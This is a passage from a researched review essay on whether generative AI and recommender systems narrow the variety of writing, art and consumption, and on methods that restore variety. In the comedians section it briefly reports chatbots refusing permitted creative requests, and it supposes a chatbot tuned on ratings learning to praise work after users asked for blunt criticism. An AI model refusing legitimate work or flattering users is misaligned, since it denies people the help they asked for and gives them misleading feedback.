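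The trend analysis examines what people published. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), another release about the paper, reports a sharp drop in variability when ChatGPT launched, followed by a further decline associated with greater use of language models. This is evidence that published writing has become more uniform, which no rewriting experiment could provide. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the people who post on a site, the topics they choose and the site's rules can all change over the same months. A drop at launch is also harder to attribute to ChatGPT than a gradual one, since few writers can have been using it in the first weeks.

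The experiment and the trend in published writing partly support each other. The experiment shows that models can reduce stylistic variety, and variety in published writing has fallen, as one would expect if many people were using them. But neither shows how much of that fall comes from AI. The models in the experiment had also all been through post-training, so the role of tuning remains unknown here too.

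### Tuning or a shared tool

If thousands of people take advice from one source, their work may converge whatever the source is like. De Rooij and Biskjaer compare their findings to fixation, a long-established psychological effect in which seeing an example limits the ideas people have afterwards. The example can come from a textbook or a chatbot, but a chatbot could have a larger effect because so many people consult it at the same time.

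Padmakumar and He's experiment is some evidence that sharing a tool doesn't fully explain the similarity, because everyone in the base-model group used the same model and their essays didn't become significantly more alike. But a base model's suggestions vary unusually widely, so two people using it receive very different advice. Sharing a tool probably matters most when its suggestions are repetitive, in which case tuning and sharing would reinforce each other.

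To separate the effect of preference tuning from the effect of many writers sharing one model, researchers would need to vary both. Some writers would use base models and others tuned versions of them. Within each group, some writers would share one model and others would each use a different one. A further group would receive suggestions from a varied set of people. Sharing might make little difference with tuned models, since Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies give similar answers.

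### Cultural resilience

Some researchers doubt that any of this will make culture uniform in the long run. Liu Xia's *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more alike?", 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, summarises the main arguments of a September 2026 Nature feature on the question. Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points to the history of globalisation, during which some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen but new small-scale cultures have kept appearing.

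On this view, people's desire to be distinctive keeps culture from becoming too uniform, and that desire grows when they worry that readers will mistake their writing for a machine's. Liu reports that more and more people deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. This reaction can't be observed in the experiments by Padmakumar and He, Doshi and Hauser, and Agarwal and colleagues, because each person took part in at most three short sessions and had no audience to impress or other reason to stand out. Doshi and Hauser acknowledge this gap and suggest a future study that rewards writers for being completely novel.

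One weakness in the argument is that people can only avoid what they notice. A reader can spot an em dash or a stock phrase in a single text, but has to read many texts on the same subject to spot a shared idea. A student who makes the same point about animal welfare as a dozen others has no way of knowing it. Even avoiding the visible habits may only partly help, because if everyone cuts the same suspect words, their vocabularies shrink in the same way.

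Acerbi's historical comparison also allows for serious losses. New subcultures did not bring back the languages that disappeared, and growing variety elsewhere may be little comfort to someone who cares about how Indian writers describe Diwali. But the comparison is a fair objection to forecasts that extend the current trend indefinitely. These experiments measure the effects of brief use, and the studies of published text cover only a few years, during which the models and people's attitudes to them have changed a great deal.

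## What research on recommender systems found

A recommender system picks which existing videos, songs or products to show each person. Recommenders have influenced what people watch and buy for much longer than chatbots have influenced what they write, and critics have long accused recommenders of steering everyone towards the same things. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of thousands of people at a time and found that a recommender can make people's choices more or less alike, depending on its design and what it is compared with. They have also tested what happens when a user asks to see less of something, which resembles an instruction in a prompt.

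### Learning from choices the system has shaped

Most recommenders learn from what people click, watch or buy. But people mostly choose from what the recommender shows them, so this data reflects both their tastes and the system's earlier recommendations. If developers retrain the system without separating the two, its past suggestions influence its future ones, creating a feedback loop.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the loop with 100 artificial users, whose tastes stayed fixed throughout. In each round, ten new items appear, the recommender ranks the items for each user, and the user picks the one with the highest value of

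n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's place in the ranking and P is how much the user expects to like it. The first factor represents people's habit of choosing from near the top. An item in second place has to appeal 1.74 times as much as the item in first place to beat it, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as much. Suppose someone likes a jazz album 1.5 times as much as a pop album, but the pop album is first and the jazz album second. They choose the pop album, and the system records this as evidence that they like pop.

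Chaney and colleagues tried four common recommendation methods. One recommends the most popular items to everyone, and another matches items' attributes to each user's past choices. The third uses the choices of the user's friends, and the fourth, matrix factorisation, uses patterns in who chose what. They compared these with an ideal recommender based on every user's true tastes. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so only similarity beyond what the ideal recommender produces is a problem.

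The researchers paired each user with the user whose profile in the system was most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. When the system trained only once, halfway through, this similarity rose slightly above the level expected with ideal recommendations and then returned to it. When the system retrained after every round, similarity kept rising under all four methods, with no matching gain in how much users liked what they chose. Even users paired at random became more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations. The popularity method increased their similarity the most, and matching by attributes increased it the least.

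Users who lost the most satisfaction relative to the ideal recommender were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most, because a system that describes everyone using a few common patterns will describe unusual people badly. This is plausible, but they compared users by satisfaction, not by how rare their tastes were. In an early test, reweighting the training data reduced the excess similarity and increased satisfaction, so retraining doesn't have to make choices more alike and users less satisfied.

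### Individual and collective diversity

The distinction between individual and collective diversity applies to what people consume as well as what they write. People often judge recommenders only by the variety in their own consumption. The blog post *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009) describes how people typically respond to worries about sameness. They say Netflix has shown them all kinds of films they had never heard of, so diversity must have increased. It may have increased for each of them while falling for Netflix's customers as a group.

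The table shows two imaginary groups of four listeners. The first follows an example in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), and the second reverses it.

| | Before | After | Genres per person | Genres across the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People converge | One each: jazz, folk, metal, opera | Everyone: jazz and folk | 1 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| People separate | Everyone: jazz and folk | One each: jazz, folk, metal, opera | 2 → 1 | 2 → 4 |

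In the first group, the recommender broadened every listener's taste, but no one listens to metal or opera anymore. Listeners in the second group each have a narrower range, but together they listen to twice as many genres.

Some studies of collective diversity measure how evenly consumption is spread across items, while others measure how much people differ from each other. If four people each listened equally to the same four genres, the group's listening would be spread as evenly as possible across those genres, but no two people would differ.

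### A retailer and a podcast shelf

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar used a mathematical model and simulations to examine why people disagreed about whether recommenders would help obscure products or bestsellers. Much of the dispute concerns collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". It relies on past sales or views, so it rarely recommends a product that few people have bought. In their simulations, individuals could buy a wider range of products even as purchases across all customers became less diverse.

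Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this over two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. The retailer randomly assigned about a tenth of visitors to see recommendations based on what other people had bought, and another tenth to see recommendations based on what others had viewed. The rest saw none. Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales in fewer types of product, and the purchase-based kind had the larger effect. The table compares purchase-based recommendations with no recommendations.

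| | No recommendations | Purchase-based recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales, top product type | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of sales, top five product types | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Other product types bought by the same customers, average for the top five | 36.2 | 51.8 |

The last row suggests that customers were combining products from more parts of the shop. But similar customers explored in the same directions, so their exploration added little to the variety of total sales. Individual diversity showed no clear change overall, though the experiment could easily have missed one, because only 1.5% of users bought anything and most of those bought a single item.

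Niche products sold more than before but lost market share. For example, if sales of a niche product rise from 10 to 11 while sales of everything else rise from 90 to 109, the niche product's share falls from 10% to about 9.2%. Its maker is slightly better off, even though the market has become more concentrated.

Holtz and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Spotify in the spring of 2019. They studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home page. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each person's music history and demographics. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

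Personalised suggestions increased podcast streams on Spotify by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried podcasts. Among people who played at least one podcast, individual diversity across Spotify's 13 podcast categories was 11.5% lower with personalised suggestions, as measured by Shannon entropy (the logarithm of the effective number of categories). Differences between listeners grew by 6.0%.

The individual result is harder to interpret because personalisation also changed who listened. Someone who plays no podcasts has a diversity of zero, so when Holtz and colleagues included everyone, average individual diversity rose by 21%. They therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw. For them, entropy fell by 0.070, equivalent to about 7% fewer effective categories, so personalisation probably did narrow what they listened to.

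Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the retailer's because the two studies used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity. Different measures can't fully explain the gap, because Holtz and colleagues also report, in an appendix, the Gini coefficient that Lee and Hosanagar used to measure concentration. It is 0 when every item is equally popular and close to 1 when a few items dominate. Across the 1,000 most popular podcasts, it fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so listening became less concentrated, while the retailer's sales became more concentrated.

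The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the contrast. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with no recommendations, while Holtz and colleagues compared personalised recommendations with a list of hits. When a whole demographic group sees the same ten hits, almost any personalised list will make its members' listening differ more from one another's. The Spotify experiment can't show whether personalisation would also have increased collective diversity compared with no podcast shelf.

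Neither experiment tested a long feedback loop. Spotify's suggestions stayed fixed for the two weeks. The retailer's system updated every three days, but it learned from the whole website, where more than three quarters of users saw no recommendations. Chaney and colleagues' prediction about repeated retraining is therefore still supported only by simulation. The effects in the Spotify experiment shrank quickly after it ended, which suggests that two weeks of personalised suggestions had little lasting influence on listening.

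### Asking to see less of something

In 2022, Mozilla tested whether YouTube's controls let people get rid of videos they don't want. *Does this button work?* summarises the results from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos.

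In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used simulated users instead. Each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as atheism or right-wing politics, then used one method up to 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The two studies' results are consistent for one control but differ sharply for another.

| Control | Mozilla: similar recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the home page |
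|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a video | 12% | 30% to 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The simulated users were far more persistent than most people. They repeatedly marked videos on the topic as "Not interested" and watched nothing new that might signal a continuing interest. Those assigned to delete their history removed 40 videos, roughly everything they had watched. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. The controls can therefore work well when someone uses them consistently, but they do much less for a person who uses them occasionally. Liu and colleagues had only five simulated users for each method and topic, so their percentages are imprecise.

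Both studies found that the controls had less effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues found no significant change there with any method, probably because those suggestions depend heavily on the video that is playing.

Mozilla's percentages come from pairs of videos that a computer model had picked as likely to be similar. Across all recommendations, *Meager and inadequate* reports that only about 2.3% were overly similar videos for people whose button did nothing. A research assistant's judgement that two videos are similar doesn't prove that the volunteer disliked the second one. YouTube failed most clearly on the most specific request, which was to stop recommending a channel. After someone made that request, videos from the channel fell from about 0.4% of recommendations to 0.1%, when the user would expect none. Mozilla couldn't rule out that some of these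 people had gone back to the channel themselves, but thought this unlikely to explain every case.

Many people don't know these controls exist. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent American adults who use YouTube, 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. TikTok's version is also hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold a video.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's "Not Interested" button in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They copied accounts so that several with the same viewing history could then behave differently. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from the rate for accounts that had never shown an interest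 in cooking.

They then ran 15 trials covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts avoided the topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. The topic counted as having returned if an account saw significantly more of it than a matching account that kept avoiding it. This happened in 11 of the 15 trials for accounts that had only skipped videos, and in 5 for accounts that had pressed the button. An explicit request therefore lasted better than an implicit one, but renewed watching could still reverse it.

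Whether this reversal is a fault depends on why the person started watching again, which the viewing record doesn't show. Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the videos back. Someone trying to give up gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment and still want TikTok to follow the earlier request.

### Where the comparison with generative models holds

Like recommender systems, preference tuning learns from pooled approval, and its results can influence the data used for later tuning. Raters can compare only the outputs they see. If a model almost never writes unrhymed poems, new comparisons between its poems will contain little evidence about how much people like unrhymed ones. This feedback loop can also span several companies' models, as when Olmo 3's developers trained it on other tuned models' answers.

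Preference tuning differs from the recommender loop in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where much of the distortion comes from an item's place in a long ranking. A rater who sees two answers side by side considers each more fairly, and a developer can deliberately include unusual answers. The simulation results are a reason to check whether repeated rounds of preference tuning narrow a model's outputs, but they can't be used to predict the size of any narrowing.

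A tuned generator also often has one default for everyone, so it is closer to Spotify's list of hits than to its personalised shelf. The increase in collective diversity on Spotify is therefore no reason to expect one from an ordinary chatbot. A generator that learned each user's taste, as in the benchmark by Ni and colleagues, might reproduce the Spotify pattern, making each person's pictures more alike but more different from other people's. That could reduce the convergence Doshi and Hauser found among stories, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted a change from their usual taste.

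Recommenders also choose from things that already exist. If Netflix never recommends a film in its catalogue, anyone who knows the title can still search for it. An unusual poem that a generator almost never writes isn't stored anywhere, but a user can describe it, and the generator may be able to write it even if nobody has written one like it before.

The YouTube and TikTok results should not be treated as estimates of how often generators override people, mainly because people can describe what they want to a generator. A viewer who clicks "Not interested" can't specify whether they object to the subject, the presenter or the violence, or what they want to see instead. A prompt for a blurred, badly lit photograph is much clearer, so returning a sharp one is less excusable than misinterpreting a click.

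The conflict between users' requests and their behaviour could still arise in a chatbot tuned on their reactions. Suppose people ask for blunt criticism of their writing but give higher ratings to replies that praise it. A chatbot tuned only on those ratings would learn to praise the writing, much as renewed watching could bring back videos that TikTok users had asked not to see.

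## What writers and artists report

Some writers and artists have described what they were trying to make with a generative model, what it produced and how they responded. Benchmarks rarely provide this information, because testers invent most of the requests and nobody needs the outputs. But these accounts come from small numbers of people who chose to take part or to publish, and they mostly concern models that developers have since replaced.

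### Thirteen writers and a story tool

For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues paid 13 published writers to spend eight weeks using Wordcraft, a text editor built on Google's language model LaMDA. They invited novelists, poets, comedians and game designers, some of whom already wrote with language models. Each participant wrote a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words, kept a journal and gave two interviews.

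Yudhanjaya Wijeratne gave Wordcraft a fantasy town whose heroes are cartographers and builders, and it kept pushing the story towards a warrior fighting off invaders. Nelly Geraldine Garcia-Rosas tried to write a lesbian romance, and Wordcraft kept suggesting that she add a man or have the women talk about friendship. These look like overrides, because both writers had made an unusual choice and the tool kept suggesting a conventional one.

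Their causes are less certain. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that such premises were rare in the training text. Google had also tuned LaMDA on annotators' judgements of which replies were safe and sensible, and the poet Michelle Taransky found that it tended not to let characters do mean things. LaMDA could process only 1,024 tokens at once, so the start of a longer story, including its premise, could fall outside that limit.

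Those 1,024 tokens also had to hold worked examples, hidden from the user, that showed LaMDA how to respond. Several examples contained the name Sarah, and Wordcraft suggested a character named Sarah for every participant's story. A writer who saw only the suggestions might well have blamed the model's training. *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, by the pseudonymous essayist gwern, describes a similar mistake. A blogger complained that Claude 4 models couldn't do even simple copyediting, but the cause was an old set of standing instructions written for ChatGPT.

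### Comedians, bland jokes and refusals

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, recruited at the 2023 Edinburgh Festival Fringe and through the researchers' own network. After about 45 minutes of writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, the comedians rated the tools' creative support at 54.6 out of 100 on average, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

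Six of the comedians called the output bland or generic. One said it stayed "very straight-laced" however much they prompted it. Several got a usable structure from the model but had to supply the jokes themselves. This is weak evidence that the models override unusual requests, because the comedians thought the models were bad at jokes in general.

Chatbots refused some requests. One comedian who writes dark material said the chatbot stopped helping, apparently because it treated the material as a sign that they were suicidal. Another found that a model refused to write a monologue about an Asian woman but wrote one from the perspective of a white man. If a model tones down a joke for safety reasons without saying so, the result may look the same as one produced by a preference for mild humour.

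Character names were closer to a default that the model applied without being asked. One participant set a scene in Sweden and got names that weren't typically Swedish. Another switched the conversation to Indian languages, and the characters were still called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Neither participant seems to have asked for local names directly, so the model had to choose the names itself, and it chose badly.

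One comedian said that "the broader appeal something has, the less great it could be", an objection that applies to pooled preferences in general. But Mirowski and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, had predicted complaints about bias, censorship, missing context and blandness, and they asked about all four. The number of people who raised a problem is therefore weak evidence of how much it would have bothered them unprompted. The researchers also acknowledge that comedians who already use AI may view it more favourably than others do.

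### Models that kept rhyming

gwern, who also wrote *Generative AI mode collapse*, returned to one poem over several years. In 2022, gwern wanted GPT-3 to continue William Empson's "This Last Pain" from the end of the second stanza, and *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard* preserves the drafts. GPT-3 couldn't rhyme reliably. The tuned models that OpenAI released that November could, but gwern gradually decided that they could *only* rhyme, and that "Hallmark blandness" had replaced the darkness of earlier models. Unable to fix this, gwern gave up.

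The drafts support the complaint about sentimentality better than the one about rhyme. Empson's stanzas rhyme, so a rhymed continuation was appropriate, and one of the ChatGPT drafts stops rhyming partway through. But the tuned models keep adding comforting lines about hope, friends and a loving mind to a poem about the damned. The earlier model's outputs were bleaker and stranger, but often didn't continue the poem at all. One is an invented piece of literary history in which Empson buries a small box in a school garden.

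Better evidence about rhyme comes from requests for poems without it. In *Bits of Grass* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote free verse. The models usually returned rhymed four-line stanzas, and mostly kept doing so after the researchers pointed this out and asked for something else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes fell back on the same kind of stanza when asked for other forms. Heuser (2025), in *Cultural Collapse*, analysed more than 15,000 AI-generated poems and found that the models still tended towards traditional verse even when the prompt ruled it out.

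These are clear overrides, and lack of skill is an unlikely explanation because leaving out rhymes is easier than finding them. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, gwern suggests that the cause is probably RLHF or raters' tastes combined with the way models split text into tokens, which obscures how words sound. This is an outsider's guess, as was janus's mistaken 2022 claim about RLHF. Models also don't always default to rhyme. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) reports that seven months of coaching got a model to write coherent free verse in Hebrew, but not consistent rhyme and metre, so the limit in that case does seem to have been skill.

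According to gwern, models' poetry recovered in late 2024 and 2025, mainly because reasoning let models move away from their defaults and because developers began to address mode collapse. Late in 2025, gwern asked several models for ten different ways to continue Empson's poem, then had them rank, criticise and rewrite the results. The final 18 candidates are far more accomplished than the 2022 drafts, and their images include an arch, a darkroom and a planet's orbit. But most make the same argument, that happiness is best kept at a distance, and 13 of the 18 include an instruction to "feign" something, a word from Empson's own ending.

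*Elegy in a Craneyard* (2026) is better evidence that the rhyming habit can be overcome. The poem, about the container cranes at the Port of Oakland, begins in Old English alliterative verse and moves through blank verse to free verse. gwern wrote it in April 2026 with several models, mostly Claude, so models of that date could write long unrhymed passages on request. Writing it took a good deal of work, including compiling a bank of technical terms, generating 20 candidate poems from each model and revising repeatedly. gwern still finds almost all ordinary chatbot poetry unsatisfying.

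A much larger sample supports the complaint about stock phrases. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 open models released in 2024 and 2025. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Even by the strictest count, each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, so the models can produce far more rhymes than they usually do. Matthews and Hamilton advise people who want variety to make unusual requests. They didn't check whether the poems kept to the requested form, so their results can't show how often newer models still rhyme when told not to.

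### Artists who miss the old image models

In the 2025 blog post *Coarse is Better*, Fernando Borretti compares pictures from Midjourney v2 and DALL-E 2, two image generators from 2022, with those Google's Nano Banana Pro made from the same prompts. Borretti finds the new model better at making images but "infinitely worse at making art".

Many of the examples show the new model, Nano Banana Pro, following the prompt too literally. Borretti asked for a Persian miniature and added "from the British Museum" only to suggest a mood. Midjourney had painted two robed figures on a floating island, but Nano Banana Pro returned a photograph of a miniature in a display case. A portrait "auctioned by Christie's" became a photograph of a framed painting in a gallery. Borretti concedes, "I suppose I got what I asked for."

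The old models often ignored the request. Borretti admits that Midjourney's alley in the Kowloon Walled City, a former slum in Hong Kong, looks nothing like the place, and he likes the picture for its vagueness. This is almost the opposite of complaining that models override requests, since a photographer who needed that alley would have done better with the new model. It also fits how well the earlier Nano Banana did when Guo and colleagues asked for bad pictures.

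Other complaints in the post are about failures to follow the request. Borretti says the portrait looks generic and doesn't resemble the work of Dante Gabriel Rossetti, the painter named in the prompt. When Borretti explicitly asked for a coarse, vague and contradictory picture of the alley, the new version was only "somewhat better" and still drab. Guo and colleagues found a different default, a bright, polished look, in some tuned models, so artists who complain about defaults may not all be describing the same one.

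The comparison is also unfair to the new model, because Borretti had saved favourites from many old pictures but shows only one or two new attempts for each prompt.

### Workarounds and what they reveal

If a few extra words in the prompt solve the problem, the model could already do what the user wanted and was only using its default where the prompt didn't specify. For *Elegy in a Craneyard*, gwern rejected the first illustrations from Nano Banana Pro as too photorealistic and asked for more stylised ideas. The next round included a harsh cyan and black woodcut, made with a prompt that ended by ruling out photorealism, and gwern thought this worked better.

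Borretti's old prompts show that image generators' default style has become more polished. Several include "trending on ArtStation", a phrase people once added to make pictures look more like popular work on a website for artists. Users of early generators needed such phrases to get a polished picture, while users today often add words to get a less polished one.

Some image generators also accept a negative prompt, a separate description of what the user doesn't want, and steer the picture away from it at each step. An artist can put "glossy" there instead of mentioning gloss in the main prompt. Midjourney offers a raw mode that applies less of its usual styling, and a "stylize" setting that controls the strength of that styling. The company evidently treats part of its look as optional, though the settings aren't evidence of whether that look comes from preference tuning.

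Personal fine-tuning goes further by training the model on work in the style the artist wants. *Fabula* (2026) summarises research by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found that writers objected to clichés, a lack of subtext and moralistic, predictable endings. They later fine-tuned models on particular authors' works, and in blind tests, judges trained in creative writing found that the models' short passages captured those authors' styles. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also attributes expert-level writing to fine-tuning on high-quality books. Models can therefore produce distinctive prose, but fine-tuning adds new examples, so it can't show whether they had this ability beforehand.

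Other writers go back to base models, often generating several short continuations at a time and keeping the best. This avoids any default that post-training introduced, but the writer has to discard a lot of rambling. Standing instructions are easier to try but less dependable. In November 2025, gwern had Gemini 3 Pro write a set of instructions for fiction and tested them on GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with mixed results.

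Some people stop using the model for a task after a poor result. *The Neruda Factory* describes its author's attempt to get a poem for a character to read aloud, in the style Pablo Neruda might have had in a medieval fantasy world. The model's first poem was terrible, so the author adapted one of Neruda's real sonnets by hand. Someone more persistent might have got a good poem from the same model.

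*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) makes a related objection to studies that use generic prompts and default settings. It compares skilled users to trained jazz musicians and generic users to tourists with a phrasebook. The objection is a good reason not to judge what models can do from their defaults. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that models override what users ask for, because someone who clearly asks for a poem without rhyme shouldn't need expertise to get one.

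### Letting the model lead

Some practitioners report that models lead them away from their own habits. The novelist Ken Liu accepted each of Wordcraft's odd suggestions and built on it, as an improviser would, and found ideas he wouldn't otherwise have explored. The poet Joseph Mosconi preferred older, smaller models such as GPT-2 because their mistakes interested him most. In Mirowski and colleagues' study, improvisers, actors and dancers rated the chatbots higher than full-time stand-up comedians did, perhaps because they are more used to building on what a partner gives them.

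Vechtomova (2025), in *Between Predictability and Randomness*, compares this use of strange text to the cut-up technique, in which writers such as William Burroughs rearranged scraps of printed pages. Vechtomova built a poem from a pool of 300 to 400 lines generated by a small, older kind of neural network, including "She walks in a better moon". Vechtomova also asked ChatGPT-4o for original lyrics, which begin "In the twilight of a memory", and found them accomplished but conventional. The comparison shows that odd fragments can be useful to a poet. It doesn't show that preference tuning made ChatGPT's lyrics conventional, because Vechtomova chose and arranged the lines of the poem but nobody edited the lyrics, and the two models differ in size and design as well as in tuning.

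Most of these writers were looking for a starting point, so they had no specific request for the model to override. Aaron Winslow, another Wordcraft participant, reported getting more interesting and original stories when the tool guided the writing than when it helped with an existing idea. Winslow, Wijeratne and the novelist Robin Sloan all began with a particular story in mind, then gave it up and wrote the one toward which Wordcraft's suggestions seemed to lead. Suggestions that writers welcome as surprises when they have no plan can override their intentions when they have already decided where the story should go.

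## Methods that restore variety

Researchers have tested several workarounds that writers use, such as asking for many versions at once or going back to a base model, and have also tried changing the training itself. Each remedy also tests what caused the loss of variety. If a different prompt brings back the missing answers, tuning had not erased them from the model, while a change to one term in the training objective that brings them back suggests that the term probably helped remove them.

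### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who trace the loss of variety to raters' typicality bias, propose a prompt called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of just one joke, and draws one at random. The user can also tell the model to give only answers with a probability below a limit, such as 10%. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower limits produced more variety.

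The method relies on a narrowed model giving the most likely reply to whatever prompt it receives. A request for one joke gets one particular joke, but a request for five gets a mixed list, because hardly any text lists the same joke five times. When asked directly for a US state, a model answered California 95% of the time. When it wrote out probabilities for the states, their averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

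Zhang and colleagues compared getting 30 answers to a prompt one at a time, in plain lists of five, and in lists of five with probabilities. They scored variety automatically as one minus the average cosine similarity between answers, expressed as a percentage. In a separate study, people rated how different the two answers in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
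|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On the automatic score, verbalized sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A plain list achieved 59% to 89% of that gain. But people saw almost no benefit from plain lists of stories, so the probabilities used in verbalized sampling may add something that the automatic score understates. With either kind of list, smaller models wrote somewhat worse answers, while larger models lost less quality and gained more variety.

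In an experiment with Tulu 3 70B, the base model's poems scored 45.4 for diversity. With ordinary prompts, which asked for one poem at a time, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO, so DPO accounted for 29% of the total loss. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30 at every stage. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompts.

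The model could still produce other poems after DPO, so DPO seems mainly to have changed which one it writes when asked for a single poem. The missing third of the variety was already gone after supervised fine-tuning. Some of it may not be worth recovering, because a base model's variety includes rambling. The result doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for a list should help whenever a model has a narrow default, whatever the reason.

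### Whether the probabilities matter

Later comparisons suggest that much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested verbalized sampling against a prompt that tells the model to list as many valid answers as it can. Each score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. For 50 answers to a set of open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain list prompt, 8.7% when that prompt also asked for probabilities, and 7.3% with Zhang and colleagues' original prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.0%, 9.2% and 9.1%, in the same order.

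This comparison covers only two fairly old models and uses a different measure. Zhang and colleagues' score rises when answers are further apart in meaning, while Liu and colleagues' counts distinct answers and gives more weight to good ones. However, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Gacha Decoding* that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They suggest that their lists did better than those in earlier work because they tuned the length of each list and collected far more answers.

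Asking for answers in a list lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from models picked at random from a pool of 18. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, and asking for all of them in a list gave 27.8. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers later in a list tended to be worse. On another set of questions, the answers were also about two thirds shorter. This may not matter for brainstorming cat names, but it makes lists a poor way to get varied long stories.

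### Rewording the prompt

A user can also ask for one answer but word the request differently. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" and of the same request for 11 other topics. They used 15 models and collected 50 answers for each combination of model, topic and wording. One rewording added the word "creative", another asked for an original metaphor that avoids clichés, and a third asked the model to draw inspiration from an unexpected field. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The last told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

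All five prompts spread the answers out in the embedding space. One measure of this spread was effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers differ. The poet prompt raised it from 43.7 to 120.2 for all models pooled, and from 17.4 to 28.9 within a single model. Longer answers can't explain this, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

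When Claude labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only slightly, from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and 3.97 with the instruction to avoid what other models would write. Neither change was statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that Claude could classify to about 35%, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. These could be new ideas that fit no existing label, or muddled metaphors with no clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their results don't show which.

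They use the experiment to answer Jiang and colleagues, who had found that min-p sampling left most of the repetition in place and concluded that developers need to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't show that prompts would fail too. A reanalysis of the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected also gives no sign that min-p increases diversity. The objection is sound, but their remedy is weaker than it first looks, because a reader tired of repetition may care more about the number of ideas than about the spread of the embeddings.

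### Rolling dice for the ideas

Geng and colleagues go further and have ordinary software make the random choices instead of the model. In Gacha decoding, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, the model first lists the decisions that a piece of writing requires, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists several options for the first decision, and the software picks one at random. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choice already made, and the software picks again. Once all the decisions are made, the model writes the piece. If a story is set in ancient Rome, for example, the later options can include gladiators, which might never appear in a list of general story ideas.

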